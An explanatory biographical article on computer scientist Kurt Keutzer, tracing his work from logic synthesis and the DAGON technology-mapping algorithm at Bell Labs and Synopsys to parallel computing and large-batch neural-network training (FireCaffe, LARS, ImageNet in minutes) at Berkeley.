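# Kurt Keutzer: a career from chip-design software to efficient AI

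## Education, Bell Labs, Synopsys and the move to Berkeley

Kurt Keutzer is an American computer scientist who has worked on software for designing chips and on the neural networks that run on them. He spent seven years at AT&T Bell Laboratories and about seven more at Synopsys, a company that sells chip-design software, where he rose to chief technology officer. In 1998 he became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where his research moved to parallel computing and later to making neural networks more efficient to train and run. UXL Foundation's *Kurt Keutzer AI HPC 2022* (2022), a short biography, covers his prizes for chip-design research and his neural-network work that cut some training times to minutes and produced networks small enough for phones. The engineering problem is similar in both fields, since the designer wants as much computation as possible from limited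 silicon, time and power.

### How software designs a chip

Digital chips are built from logic gates, tiny circuits of roughly four transistors that take inputs of 0 or 1 and output a 0 or 1. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. In the 1960s and early 1970s, a chip with a few hundred gates counted as complex, according to Synopsys' annual report, *Form 10-K* (1996). Engineers designed such chips entirely by hand. By the late 1980s, factories could make chips with hundreds of thousands of gates, too many to draw one at a time.

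Electronic design automation (EDA) is software that helps engineers design, check and lay out chips. Early programs automated the layout, the position of each transistor and wire. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, engineers began to draw gate diagrams, or schematics, on a computer. Hardware description languages followed, which let designers describe what a circuit should do in text much like a computer program. They had limited use at first because no software could turn the text into gates.

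Logic synthesis is that missing translation. Suppose a designer wants an output of 1 whenever *a* and *b* are both 1, or *a* and *c* are both 1. A literal translation is (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*), which takes three gates. The expression *a* AND (*b* OR *c*) always gives the same answer and takes two. A synthesis program searches for rewrites like this throughout a circuit. It also has to consider speed, because a signal takes time to pass through each gate, and the slowest route through the circuit, called the critical path, limits how fast the chip can run. A circuit with more gates can be better if its critical path is shorter.

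The program must also choose which real parts will implement the abstract circuit, a step called technology binding or technology mapping. A chip manufacturer supplies these parts as a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits of known size and speed. One cell might be a plain AND gate, while another might replace several gates and take up less space. Keutzer's 1987 program DAGON performs technology binding.

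### What a neural network computes

A neural network is also a program, but many adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine its behavior instead of rules written line by line. A network that labels photographs multiplies the brightness of each pixel by parameters, adds up the results and applies some more simple arithmetic. It repeats this through a series of layers to produce a score for each possible label. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the answers are, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the trained network on new data.

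Most of the arithmetic in training and inference is matrix multiplication, the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Much of it can happen at the same time, which suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. But the arithmetic units sit idle when the numbers don't reach them in time. Keutzer had already studied the overhead of moving data between processors in his doctoral thesis.

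### Indiana and Bell Labs

Keutzer earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Maharishi International University in 1978 and a doctorate in computer science from Indiana University in 1984. His thesis, *From paracomputer to ultracomputer*, deals with two models of a parallel machine. In a paracomputer, any processor can reach any cell of one shared memory in a single unit of time. This model is convenient for theorists, but by the time of the thesis critics had attacked it for ignoring communication. In the more realistic ultracomputer, each processor has its own memory and communicates with the others over a sparse network, so data bound for a distant processor has to pass through several others.

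Keutzer asked how well algorithms for the idealized machine carry over to the realistic one. To help answer this, he searched for combinations of algorithm and network that kept the original running time and, where possible, the original number of processors. The main case was matrix multiplication. The combination he found gave the strongest upper bound then known for the problem (a guarantee that it needs no more than a stated amount of some resource).

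The rest of the thesis concerns basic operations that any such machine needs: collecting data from many processors, broadcasting it to all of them and routing it between them. Keutzer worked out both upper and lower bounds for these operations. A lower bound is a proven limit that no algorithm can beat. For example (this one is not from the thesis), if each processor that holds a message can pass it to one other processor per step, the number of holders at most doubles each time, so a message that starts at one processor needs at least ten steps to reach 1,024.

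Keutzer's supervisor was very probably Edward L. Robertson, whose doctorate was in the theory of computational complexity. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Edward Lowell Robertson III* page and Neurotree's *Kurt Keutzer* page both list Keutzer as Robertson's student at Indiana in 1984. Both sites accept user submissions, and one entry could be based on the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a university record would be.

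From Indiana, Keutzer went straight to the research division of AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1984, by the account in SC19's *Kurt Keutzer*, a biography from the 2019 supercomputing conference. There he turned from the theory of parallel machines to logic synthesis. DAGON belongs to these years. So does a 1988 book with Dwight Hill, Don Shugard and John Fishburn, *Algorithms and Techniques for VLSI Layout Synthesis*, on producing chip layouts automatically. (VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, the packing of very many transistors onto one chip.)

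### Synopsys

General Electric, like Bell Labs, was working on synthesis. The engineer Aart de Geus led a team there that built SOCRATES, an expert system. Expert systems apply rules written by human specialists, and in SOCRATES a rule could replace a small pattern of gates with a better equivalent. The program handled combinational logic, meaning circuits whose outputs depend only on their present inputs.

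Synopsys' *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders*, from January 1998, gives de Geus's years at General Electric (GE) as 1982 to 1986. When GE pulled out of the semiconductor business, de Geus persuaded it to put $400,000 into a spin-off in return for shares. He and two colleagues from the team, David Gregory and Bill Krieger, founded Optimal Solutions in North Carolina in December 1986. The firm moved to Silicon Valley the next year and took the name Synopsys, a contraction of "synthesis and optimization systems".

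Designers did not trust the results of synthesis at first. In Electronic Design's *Technology X*, one of the early developers recalls that engineers could not tell what the computer had done, or even whether the output was still their circuit. The developers had to write another program to turn the output back into a schematic that engineers could check. The same developer later saw synthesis used on a design of almost 7 million gates and described it as 100,000 times as complex as the first one, which implies that the first had about 70 gates.

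Synopsys released its main product, Design Compiler, in 1988. EE Journal (2008) credits the company's synthesis software with starting the industry's move from drawing schematics to describing circuits in a hardware description language. In its 1996 report, Synopsys told investors that its synthesis products typically cut circuit area by up to 25 percent and improved critical-path timing by about 30 percent compared with older tools. The report describes no test to support these figures. It also says that designers could move a circuit to a new manufacturing process by rerunning synthesis with a different cell library instead of redrawing the circuit, which is easier to accept without a test.

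By then the company sold more than synthesis software. Its products included simulators for checking a design before manufacture, models of more than 13,000 existing chips, and libraries of reusable circuit blocks. Its Behavioral Compiler, introduced in 1994, took a still more abstract description of a design, in the form of an algorithm, and helped the designer pick an architecture for it. In September 1996 Synopsys had 1,716 employees, 548 of them in research and development. Its spending on research and development had doubled in two years, from $41.3 million to $84.2 million.

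Keutzer joined Synopsys in 1991, a few months before the company sold shares to the public in February 1992. According to his SC19 biography, he "ultimately" became chief technology officer and senior vice-president of research. The biography doesn't date the promotion or link him to a particular product, so the record of his daily work at Synopsys is thin. The company's 1996 report describes an advanced research group that was responsible for exploring new uses for the core technology, moving new techniques into existing products, and maintaining research ties with universities and industry. One would expect a senior vice-president of research to oversee roughly this work, but the description doesn't name the group's head.

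Keutzer remained an active researcher while working for Synopsys, a software vendor. The MaRDI portal's *Kurt Keutzer* page, from a database of mathematical research, lists two 1993 papers on delay faults in networks of multiplexors, circuits that select one of several inputs. A delay fault is a manufacturing defect that makes a circuit too slow but leaves its logic correct. Such faults are hard to catch because the chip still gives right answers if it runs slowly enough, and the papers concern how well tests can expose them. In 1994 Keutzer published the textbook *Logic Synthesis* with Srinivas Devadas and Abhijit Ghosh. He also served, with Synopsys as his affiliation, on the *Technical Program Committee* of the 1995 Design Automation Conference, an annual EDA research meeting.

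*The future of logic synthesis and physical design in deep-submicron process geometries* (Keutzer, Newton and Shenoy, 1997) addressed chips whose smallest features measure well under a thousandth of a millimeter. At that scale, the wires between gates account for much of the delay, but synthesis runs before layout, so it has to choose gates without knowing how long the wires will be. The problem mattered commercially to Synopsys, which had warned investors in 1996 that logic design and layout would need tighter integration and that, unlike its rival Cadence, it had no layout tools of its own.

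### Why Synopsys won

According to SemiWiki, Cadence's synthesis product, Synergy, struggled against Design Compiler, and the company eventually canceled it. The writer of that account had no apparent loyalty to Synopsys, having been vice-president of engineering at Ambit, which Cadence then bought.

After Synopsys had won the synthesis market, Keutzer sought out all the former competitors he could still find and asked why they thought it had happened. Most answered that their own product had been a great success by the measures they had set, and that perhaps Synopsys had better marketing. Only one admitted, "We just blew it." Keutzer told this story in an interview with Krishna Rangasayee, the chief executive of the chip company SiMa.ai (*A Conversation with a Pioneer of Deep Learning at the Edge*, Rangasayee, 2023).

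Keutzer's lesson was that a company has to ask itself honestly where it stands. His story is weaker as an explanation of the market, because he was on the winning side, told it decades later while complimenting the interviewer's company, and named none of the competitors. It also leaves open whether the marketing theory was partly right. It does suggest that several firms were measuring something other than what their customers cared about, which is an easy mistake because a program in this field can be judged on area, speed, running time or ease of use.

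### Berkeley and the honors

Keutzer moved to Berkeley in 1998 as a professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Synopsys already had a close tie to the department through Richard Newton, Keutzer's co-author on the 1997 paper. Newton had taught at Berkeley since 1979, and Synopsys lists him as a director from 1987 to 1991 and again from 1995, and as a paid consultant. Newton may have had something to do with the move, but this is only a guess.

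The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had already made Keutzer a Fellow, its highest grade of membership, in 1996. The citation, which the author index entry *Kurt Keutzer* reproduces, is for logic synthesis and computer-aided design, particularly algorithms for "the optimization of area, delay, testability, and power of digital circuits". Synopsys sold tools for all four goals that year, so his research dealt with things chip designers would pay to improve, though this doesn't prove that the tools used his algorithms.

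Keutzer received more honors in 2013, when the Design Automation Conference looked back over its history at its 50th meeting. DAC-Cast's *Meditations on EDA & AI with Kurt Keutzer* (2023), the conference podcast's page for an interview with him, lists him among the ten most-cited authors and one of his papers among the ten most-cited papers. He was also one of only three people to have won four of the conference's best paper awards. UXL Foundation's biography lists the same honors in similar words, so the two biographies probably share a source. The best paper awards reflect a committee's judgment of new work, while the citation honors reflect how much other researchers used the work over the years. Neither biography names the much-cited paper, but it is probably DAGON.

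## DAGON: choosing the parts of a chip automatically

Technology binding is the task of choosing a set of library cells that computes the same outputs as the abstract circuit while minimizing a total such as area. Choosing one cell rules out others that could cover some of the same gates, and a big chip has too many combinations to try them all.

*DAGON* (Keutzer, 1987) borrowed a solution from compilers, which translate software into a processor's instructions. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, one processor may need a multiply instruction followed by an add, while another has a single instruction that does both. The compiler has to pick the most efficient sequence from the instructions available. Technology binding is much the same problem, except that it chooses cells to implement a circuit instead of instructions to implement a program. De Micheli's survey *Cell-based logic optimization* credits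 Keutzer with recognizing the similarity. This was useful because compiler researchers already had fast algorithms and working tools for their version of the problem. DAGON used one of these tools, twig, to do its matching.

### From a circuit to a set of trees

DAGON first rewrites the circuit using only NAND and NOT gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when all its inputs are 1, and a NOT gate, or inverter, flips its single input. These two are enough to build any combinational circuit. An AND is a NAND followed by an inverter, and an OR is a NAND with an inverter on each input.

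The library cells must also be expressed as NANDs and inverters. An AND-OR-INVERT cell, which computes NOT((*a* AND *b*) OR *c*), becomes a small pattern of two NANDs and two inverters. Once the circuit and the cells share this form, the program can find places for a cell by comparing shapes. But some functions have several such forms. A four-input AND, for example, can be a chain of gates or a balanced tree, and the program will miss matches unless the library has a pattern for each form.

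The rewritten circuit is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Its gates are points, its wires are one-way arrows between them, and no path leads back to where it started. Such graphs are hard to cover well when gates share inputs, so DAGON cuts the graph into trees wherever one gate feeds several others. Within a tree, every gate feeds at most one other gate. The tree's output is its root and its inputs are its leaves. A gate that feeds several others becomes the root of its own tree, and the trees that use its signal treat it as an ordinary input.

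### Finding the cheapest cover

For each gate in a tree, twig lists every library pattern that fits when its top is placed at that gate. It uses the Aho-Corasick algorithm, originally a way to search a text for many words in one pass. The running time for a tree is at most proportional to its size multiplied by the size of the pattern set, so with a fixed library, a circuit twice as large takes about twice as long.

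The remaining step is to choose among the matches so that together they cover the whole tree. DAGON does this by dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem once, stores the answers and builds larger answers from them. It works from the leaves up. If *C*(*n*) is the lowest cost of producing the signal at gate *n*, then

*C*(*n*) = the minimum, over all matches *m* at *n*, of [cost of *m* + the sum of *C*(*l*) over the inputs *l* of *m*].

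A signal that enters the tree from outside has zero cost. The result is optimal because the parts of the tree below a cell's inputs never overlap, so the lowest-cost choice for one part doesn't affect the others.

Keutzer's example measures cell width in grids. An inverter takes 2 grids and a two-input NAND takes 3. The tree has an inverter at its root, and the best cover of everything below it takes 11 grids, so using a plain inverter at the root would bring the total to 13. An AND-OR-INVERT cell also fits at the root. It takes 4 grids and covers the whole tree except for one NAND, which adds 3. DAGON chooses this larger cell because it brings the total down to 7.

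A second example, from De Micheli, shows why the program has to wait before it commits to a cell. The cell costs are 2 for an inverter, 3 for a NAND, 4 for an AND and 5 for an OR. The root is a NAND with an inverter on each input, and another NAND feeds one of those inverters. That inverter and the NAND below it have a total cost of 5 as separate cells but 4 as a single AND cell, so the AND is the better choice so far. With a NAND cell at the root and an inverter cell on its other input, the total is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. However, a single OR cell can cover the root and both inverters, leaving only the lower NAND, for a total of 5 + 3 = 8. A program that had already committed to the AND cell would have ended up with 9.

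### Results and the comparison with SOCRATES

Keutzer ran DAGON on a VAX 8650, a large minicomputer of the time. The test circuits were a set of benchmarks that Aart de Geus, the leader of the SOCRATES team, had described at the previous year's Design Automation Conference. Kounalakis, in *Performing Technology Mapping and Optimization by DAG Covering*, reprints the results for 11 circuits, including these five:

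| Circuit | Gates, NAND/NOT version | Gates, DAGON | Grids, NAND/NOT version | Grids, DAGON | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rd53 | 36 | 19 | 109 | 79 | 0.1 |
| rd73 | 90 | 47 | 275 | 196 | 0.3 |
| duke2 | 338 | 251 | 1,013 | 851 | 1.2 |
| lmtc | 908 | 660 | 2,559 | 2,078 | 3.1 |
| pla4 | 1,478 | 1,022 | 4,338 | 3,465 | 5.6 |

Across all 11 circuits, total width fell by about 20 percent, with individual savings between 16 and 29 percent. The number of gates fell by a larger percentage than the width because the cells that replace several gates are wider. The running times fit the theory fairly well. The circuit pla4 has about 16 times as many gates as rd73 and took about 19 times as long.

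The table compares DAGON's results with a plain NAND/NOT version of each circuit, not with a rival program's output. Some of these baseline circuits average more than 3 grids per gate, so they must include NANDs with more than two inputs and aren't quite the most naive versions possible. Still, almost any program that made sensible use of larger cells would have beaten them. The table shows that DAGON was fast and saved space, but not that it saved more space than its competitors.

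Keutzer compared DAGON's running times with those of SOCRATES, General Electric's rule-based program. *A Rule-Based System for Optimizing Combinational Logic* (De Geus and Cohen, 1985) describes SOCRATES's control mechanism, which uses "various backup strategies" to choose which rule to apply. Applying one rule can create or destroy the opportunity for another, so finding a good result may require trying several changes in sequence and then undoing them. DAGON was faster because it computes one cost per gate and does no such search.

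SOCRATES was more general than DAGON because its rules could describe changes that don't fit the shape of a tree, and users could add their own rules through a module that encoded them automatically. The later version described in *SOCRATES* (Gregory, De Geus and colleagues, 1986) also started at an earlier stage, from Boolean equations, and simplified the logic before choosing cells. DAGON largely keeps the circuit's existing structure, but it guarantees an optimal cover of each tree, which a set of rules can't do.

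### What the cuts lose

The guarantee holds only within each tree. A small circuit in De Micheli's survey shows the problem, although the survey uses it for a different purpose. The signal *x* = *b* OR *c* feeds two AND gates, whose other inputs are *a* and *d*. AND and OR cells each have a cost of 4, and a cell that does an OR followed by an AND has a cost of 5. If a program cuts the circuit at *x*, no cell can span the cut, so the circuit needs three cells with a total cost of 12. Two of the combined cells can implement the same circuit with a total cost of 10, even though they compute the OR twice.

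Keutzer accepted this loss because finding the optimal cover of a whole graph is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for all of them, and most researchers doubt that one exists. *Survey on Instruction Selection* (2013), a review of compiler methods, gives a proof for the general covering problem. The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It turns the formula into a graph and a set of patterns, and the optimal cover meets a certain target only if the formula can be made true. A fast algorithm that always found optimal covers would therefore solve satisfiability quickly too. In 1989 Keutzer and a co-author, D. Richards, showed that covering circuits for minimum area is also this hard.

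Kounalakis describes several ways DAGON can recover part of what the cuts lose, though they don't restore the guarantee. Its matching can consider the whole circuit, including how many gates a signal feeds and whether the signal's inverse already exists. Reusing an existing inverse can save an inverter. Flip-flops, which store a bit between steps, often supply both a value and its inverse, and DAGON can use either. It can also look for gates that have become redundant where two neighboring trees meet.

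Keutzer also admitted that DAGON was weak on timing. If every cell had a fixed delay, the program would only need to replace the sum in its formula with a maximum, because a cell has to wait for its slowest input. But a cell's delay depends on its load, the electrical burden of whatever it drives. DAGON works from the inputs toward the output, so when it chooses a cell, it hasn't yet chosen the cells that this one will drive.

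### Later mapping methods

*Technology Mapping and Optimization Algorithms for Logic Synthesis of Advanced Technologies* (Tempia Calvino, 2024) traces much of the later work back to DAGON. Richard Rudell extended the method to handle timing better by storing several best matches at each gate, one for each load the gate might have to drive. This made the result optimal for trees again under a more realistic model of delay. The extension kept Keutzer's single pass from the inputs but carried more information along.

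Other researchers found ways to let cells cross the cuts between trees. The mapper in MIS, a synthesis system from Berkeley, divided a circuit into overlapping cones, each containing an output and everything that feeds it, but this meant building some logic twice. *Delay-Optimal Technology Mapping by DAG Covering*, by Kukimoto, Brayton and Sawkar (1998), removed the cuts entirely when the goal is speed. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, which concerns area. Each copy of a gate adds area, but if delays are fixed it slows nothing down, so a program can find the fastest way to produce each signal without considering what else uses that signal.

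In figures that Kounalakis reprints for five circuits and one cell library, mapping the whole graph cut delay by 18 to 26 percent compared with mapping trees, but increased area by 16 to 126 percent. With another library, one of the five circuits came out both faster and smaller. Modern programs rely on rules of thumb to reduce area when mapping whole graphs. One common rule, area flow, divides the area of a shared gate among the gates that use it.

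Assuming fixed delays is partly justified because manufacturers offer the same cell in several sizes, and a larger one can drive a heavier load without slowing down. A mapper can therefore choose the type of cell first, assume a delay, and leave a later program to pick a size that achieves it. Stok, Iyer and Sullivan, in *Wavefront Technology Mapping*, used such a delay model to get the fastest possible mapping of a whole graph. According to Tempia Calvino, this is now the most common approach. But libraries have a limited number of sizes, and *GNN-based Path-aware multi-view Circuit Learning for Technology Mapping* (2026) still criticizes mappers for treating a cell's delay as independent of its surroundings.

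DAGON also ignored the wires. In *Layout Driven Technology Mapping* (1991), Pedram and Bhat cited recent estimates that wiring took up more than half of a chip's area. A mapper that counts only cell area tends to choose one large cell with many inputs, even if the signals need long wires to reach it from distant parts of the chip. Their program, Lily, kept an estimate of where each gate would sit and included wire length in the total it minimized. It still used dynamic programming, as DAGON had. Keutzer took up the same gap between synthesis and layout in the 1997 paper with Newton and Shenoy, ten years after DAGON.

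Keutzer's pattern matching compares how gates are arranged, so it can miss a cell when the circuit uses a different NAND/NOT form. Boolean matching, which Frédéric Mailhot introduced, avoids this problem by comparing what a group of gates computes. It became the usual method, but it is practical only for cells with up to about six inputs, and recent libraries have cells with as many as nine. Tempia Calvino brought back pattern matching for the large cells and used Boolean matching for the rest, which reduced area by 6.5 percent on average compared with Boolean matching alone.

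Dependence on the starting circuit has been harder to remove. Lehman, Watanabe and colleagues (1997), in *Logic decomposition during technology mapping*, packed many equivalent versions of a circuit into one graph so that the mapper could choose among them. This widens the search, but *Revisit Choice Network for Synthesis and Technology Mapping* (2025) finds that the final circuit can still depend too much on the original's structure. Mappers choose cells one at a time using local criteria, and early choices limit later ones.

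Most of these methods changed one part of DAGON and kept the rest, and De Micheli writes that most covering methods use a framework similar to Keutzer's. In 2023 the Design Automation Conference (DAC) named DAGON its Most Influential Paper of the 1980s. The conference was giving the award for the first time, and it chose one paper from each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s for "substantial academic and/or industrial impact" since publication.

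## Parallel computing at Berkeley and faster training

In his first years at Berkeley, Keutzer still worked on chip design. With David Chinnery, a doctoral student, he studied why chips designed with automated tools ran several times slower than hand-designed chips made with the same manufacturing process. Their book *Closing the Gap Between ASIC & Custom* (2002) traces the difference to several causes whose effects multiply. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip for one kind of product, usually built from standard cells. Custom designers split a calculation into more and shorter stages, so a signal passes through fewer gates in each clock cycle. They also size transistors for the load they drive and use faster types of circuit that cell libraries leave out. A company that makes its own processors can test each chip and sell the faster ones at a higher rated speed,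 while an ASIC designer has to promise a speed that even the slow chips will reach. Better design software can close only part of this gap. A second volume, published in 2007, dealt with power consumption.

The Mescal project studied processors built for one application, such as forwarding network traffic. These processors run software, so they are easier to change than fixed circuits, and their special instructions make them faster at their own job than general-purpose processors. In *Building ASIPs* (2005), Matthias Gries and Keutzer set out a design method in which the designer starts from benchmark programs, compares many candidate designs, and plans early for how programmers will use the result. Programming was difficult because many of these chips contained large numbers of small processors, such as the 192 in Cisco's Metro network chip.

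### Why processors became parallel

Desktop computers soon had the same difficulty. For most of the previous 20 years, processor performance had doubled about every 18 months, and existing programs ran faster without any changes. Designers achieved this with higher clock rates and more elaborate circuits, both of which used more power. Eventually the chips couldn't get rid of the heat. In its 2005 roadmap, the semiconductor industry still predicted clock rates above 10 GHz by 2008, but Intel's products fell far short. Manufacturers instead put several simpler processors, or cores, on each chip.

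Extra cores don't speed up a program written as a single sequence of instructions, and even a parallel program usually has some sequential work. If that work takes 10 percent of the running time on one core, 100 cores make the program only about 9 times as fast. Replacing ten of the small cores with one large core that does the sequential work twice as fast raises the speedup to almost 17, so the best design depends on the software.

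A group of Berkeley researchers, including Keutzer, David Patterson and James Demmel, began meeting in February 2005 to discuss parallelism, according to Patterson's slides for the Hot Chips conference. The meetings led to *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* in December 2006. The report lists its eleven authors alphabetically, but in HPCwire's *Confronting Parallelism* (2007), co-author John Shalf calls Keutzer one of the lead authors and credits him with the sentence that describes the move to parallelism as "actually a retreat from even greater challenges". The industry had turned to parallelism because it had run out of ways to make a single processor faster, not because of a breakthrough in parallel programming.

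Patterson summarized the recommendations in the same interview. Chips should have hundreds or thousands of simple cores instead of four or eight complex ones. Programmers should be able to write code without knowing the number of cores. Software called autotuners should try many versions of a routine on the actual machine and keep the fastest.

The group also looked for kinds of computation that recur across many fields, such as arithmetic on large matrices, and called them "dwarfs". It started with a list of seven from scientific computing and checked that list against other areas, including machine learning and chip-design software. Judging only by his background, Keutzer probably contributed to the chip-design part.

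In an online discussion, Patterson (2008) wrote that the authors now realized they had really been talking about design patterns. A design pattern, an idea from the architect Christopher Alexander, is a reusable solution to a recurring problem. Keutzer took the idea further at the Parallel Computing Laboratory, or Par Lab, where Berkeley Lab lists him and Demmel among the principal investigators. In the abstract of his talk for Bodik, Keutzer and Kubiatowicz's *Three Technical Talks by Faculty Members of the UPCRC*, he argued that parallel programs depend above all on good software architecture, which should be based on design patterns.

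The Par Lab combined two sets of patterns. Structural patterns describe how the parts of a program connect, and computational patterns, formerly called dwarfs, describe the computations those parts perform. A pattern doesn't produce code, so the lab also planned frameworks, in which experts write the difficult parallel parts once and other programmers fill in the rest. The researchers used patterns to design programs for image search, speech recognition and the timing analysis of circuits. Most people who train neural networks today work in a similar way, since a framework such as PyTorch handles the GPU for them, though the Par Lab's patterns didn't necessarily lead to this.

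### Support vector machines on a GPU

In *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer (2008) ran an older learning method, the support vector machine, on a $300 graphics card. A support vector machine learns a boundary between two classes of examples. During training it gives each example a weight, and the examples with weights above zero are called support vectors. To classify a new example, the program compares it with every support vector.

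The training algorithm changes only two weights at a time, but after each change the program has to update a value for every training example and then search these values for the next pair of weights. Catanzaro and colleagues gave each example its own thread, a small stream of instructions, so that the GPU's 128 processors could do the updates in parallel. The search ran in two stages, first within blocks of threads and then across blocks, because threads in different blocks couldn't easily communicate. The program also kept the results of earlier comparisons in the GPU's memory to avoid repeating them.

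The program could use either of two rules to pick the next pair. The more careful rule usually needed fewer rounds, but each round took 1.9 times as long on average. On Forest, a set of 561,012 examples, it finished in 24 minutes, compared with 76 for the simple rule. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the simple rule was faster, taking 8 minutes compared with 14. The program therefore tested both rules from time to time and used whichever was making faster progress. This took 8 minutes on MNIST, about the same as the simple rule, and 34 on Forest, about 10 minutes longer than the careful rule.

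The baseline was LIBSVM, a standard program for the same task, running on a 2.66 GHz Intel Core 2 Duo. Training was 9 to 35 times as fast on the GPU across six datasets. LIBSVM had taken more than 18 hours to train on one of them, Forest. Classification was 81 to 138 times as fast on the GPU, with identical accuracy on the five datasets tested.

These classification figures overstate the GPU's advantage. The researchers also wrote a better classifier for the ordinary processor, and the GPU was only 5 to 24 times faster than that one. On MNIST the advantage fell from 138 times to 4.9, so most of the original speedup had come from better software, though even a factor of 5 was a lot for a $300 card. They reported no similarly improved training program for the ordinary processor, so the training speedups may be inflated in the same way.

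Catanzaro later worked on neural networks at NVIDIA and then on speech recognition at Baidu, before returning to NVIDIA to lead its applied deep learning research.

### Splitting training across machines

To update a neural network, the training program computes the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which the error changes. It averages the gradient over a batch of examples. The learning rate, or step size, controls how far the parameters then move.

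In data parallelism, every machine has a full copy of the network and works on its own share of the batch. The machines then add up their gradients so that all the copies make the same update. In model parallelism, each machine holds part of the network and passes intermediate results to the others. With data parallelism, doubling the number of machines halves the arithmetic each one does per batch, but the gradient stays the same size, so the machines eventually spend most of their time waiting for gradients from each other.

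*FireCaffe* (Iandola, Ashraf and colleagues, 2015) addressed this bottleneck. Keutzer was the paper's last author, and Forrest Iandola was his student, who later led the work on SqueezeNet, a very small network. The group used up to 128 GPUs of the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge, which had much faster connections than ordinary Ethernet. They also chose networks with few parameters, because their gradients are smaller. Network-in-Network was about as accurate as the better-known AlexNet but had 30 megabytes of parameters instead of 249.

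The researchers also changed how the machines add up gradients. A common method sends them all to one machine, the parameter server, which returns the total. If the gradient has size |*W*|, there are *p* workers and each connection carries *B* bytes per second, this takes at least

|*W*| × *p* / *B* seconds.

FireCaffe used a reduction tree. Pairs of machines combine their gradients, then pairs of those totals are combined, and so on up to a single total, which travels back down. The time is about

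|*W*| × 2 log₂(*p*) / *B* seconds.

With 128 workers, the factor that multiplies |*W*| / *B* falls from 128 to 14. Doubling the number of workers adds only 2 to it, whereas the parameter server's time doubles.

Larger batches helped too, because the machines exchange gradients once per batch. On 32 GPUs, Network-in-Network trained 13 times as fast as on one GPU when the batch size was 256, and 23 times as fast when it was 1,024. On 128 GPUs the speedup was 39 times, which cut training from 5.8 days to 3.6 hours. Accuracy fell slightly, from 58.9 to 58.6 percent. Training time for the larger GoogLeNet fell from 21 days to 10.5 hours, a speedup of 47 times, and its accuracy stayed at 68.3 percent.

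The paper's subtitle describes this as "near-linear acceleration", which overstates it somewhat. A linear speedup on 128 GPUs would be 128 times, and GoogLeNet got about 37 percent of that. But the shortfall probably mattered little to a researcher who could try a new network overnight instead of waiting three weeks.

### Large batches and LARS

Iandola and colleagues raised GoogLeNet's batch size from 32 to 1,024 and tried five step sizes. The network matched its original accuracy only with a step size of 0.08. It learned nothing with the two larger step sizes and lost accuracy with the two smaller ones.

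A larger batch, however, means fewer updates. ImageNet, the usual benchmark at the time, has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Ninety passes through it take 450,000 updates with a batch size of 256 but only about 3,500 with 32,768. To make the network learn as much from far fewer updates, researchers usually multiplied the step size by the same factor as the batch size. This works until the updates become so large that training breaks down. Warm-up, which means starting with a small step size and raising it gradually, helps but doesn't remove the limit.

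*Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) reported that AlexNet's accuracy fell from about 58 percent with a batch size of 512 to 44.8 percent with 8,192, even with warm-up. Other researchers had suggested that large batches lead to networks that fit the training data but do worse on new data. The paper tested this explanation by comparing a modified AlexNet's error on training and test data. The gap between the two errors did not differ significantly between large and small batches, so the problem was that the network hadn't trained well enough.

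They traced the instability to differences between layers. For each layer, they divided the norm of its parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the norm of its gradient. After one update of the modified AlexNet, this ratio was 5.76 in the first layer and 1,345 in a later one. A step size that suited the later layer could be far too large for the first.

Their method, layer-wise adaptive rate scaling (LARS), gives each layer its own step size. Without some refinements, the update for a layer with parameters *w* and gradient *g* is

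*w* ← *w* − *γη* × (‖*w*‖ / ‖*g*‖) × *g*.

Here *γ* is a step size shared by the whole network, and *η* is a small constant that limits how much any layer can change in one step. Dividing by ‖*g*‖ keeps only the gradient's direction, and multiplying by ‖*w*‖ makes the change proportional to the size of the layer's parameters. If *γη* is 0.01, every layer changes by 1 percent of its size, whatever the size of its gradient.

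With LARS, AlexNet reached 58.2 percent accuracy at a batch size of 8,192, almost the same as with small batches. According to the abstract, ResNet-50, a deeper image network, scaled to a batch size of about 32,000 "without loss in accuracy", but in the results its accuracy fell from 73.0 to 72.3 percent.

Biographies credit Keutzer with helping to develop LARS, but he isn't an author of this paper. Yang You, a Berkeley doctoral student, and Igor Gitman of Carnegie Mellon did the work as interns at NVIDIA, where Boris Ginsburg was a researcher. Keutzer contributed later, when he and Demmel worked with You on using LARS at a much larger scale. The original experiments used only eight GPUs, which processed the largest batches in pieces, so they showed that large batches could work but not how much time such batches would save.

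### ImageNet in minutes

In *ImageNet Training in Minutes*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2017) measured the time saved. They estimated that training ResNet-50 took 14 days on one GPU, but that the fastest supercomputer of the day could do the arithmetic in five seconds if it worked at full speed. They used Stampede 2, a supercomputer in Texas, with either ordinary Intel server CPUs or Intel's Knights Landing chips, which were built for parallel work.

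| Network | Hardware | Batch size | Passes | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1,024 CPUs | 32,768 | 100 | 11 minutes | 58.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16 KNLs | 256 | 90 | 45 hours | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 512 KNLs | 32,768 | 90 | 1 hour | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 KNLs | 32,768 | 90 | 20 minutes | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 KNLs | 32,768 | 64 | 14 minutes | 74.9% |

Facebook had trained ResNet-50 in an hour on 256 GPUs with a batch size of 8,192, using a larger step size and warm-up. The accuracy of Facebook's method dropped from 76.3 to 72.4 percent when the batch size rose to about 32,000. With LARS, accuracy stayed at its baseline at that size but fell to 73.2 percent at about 64,000.

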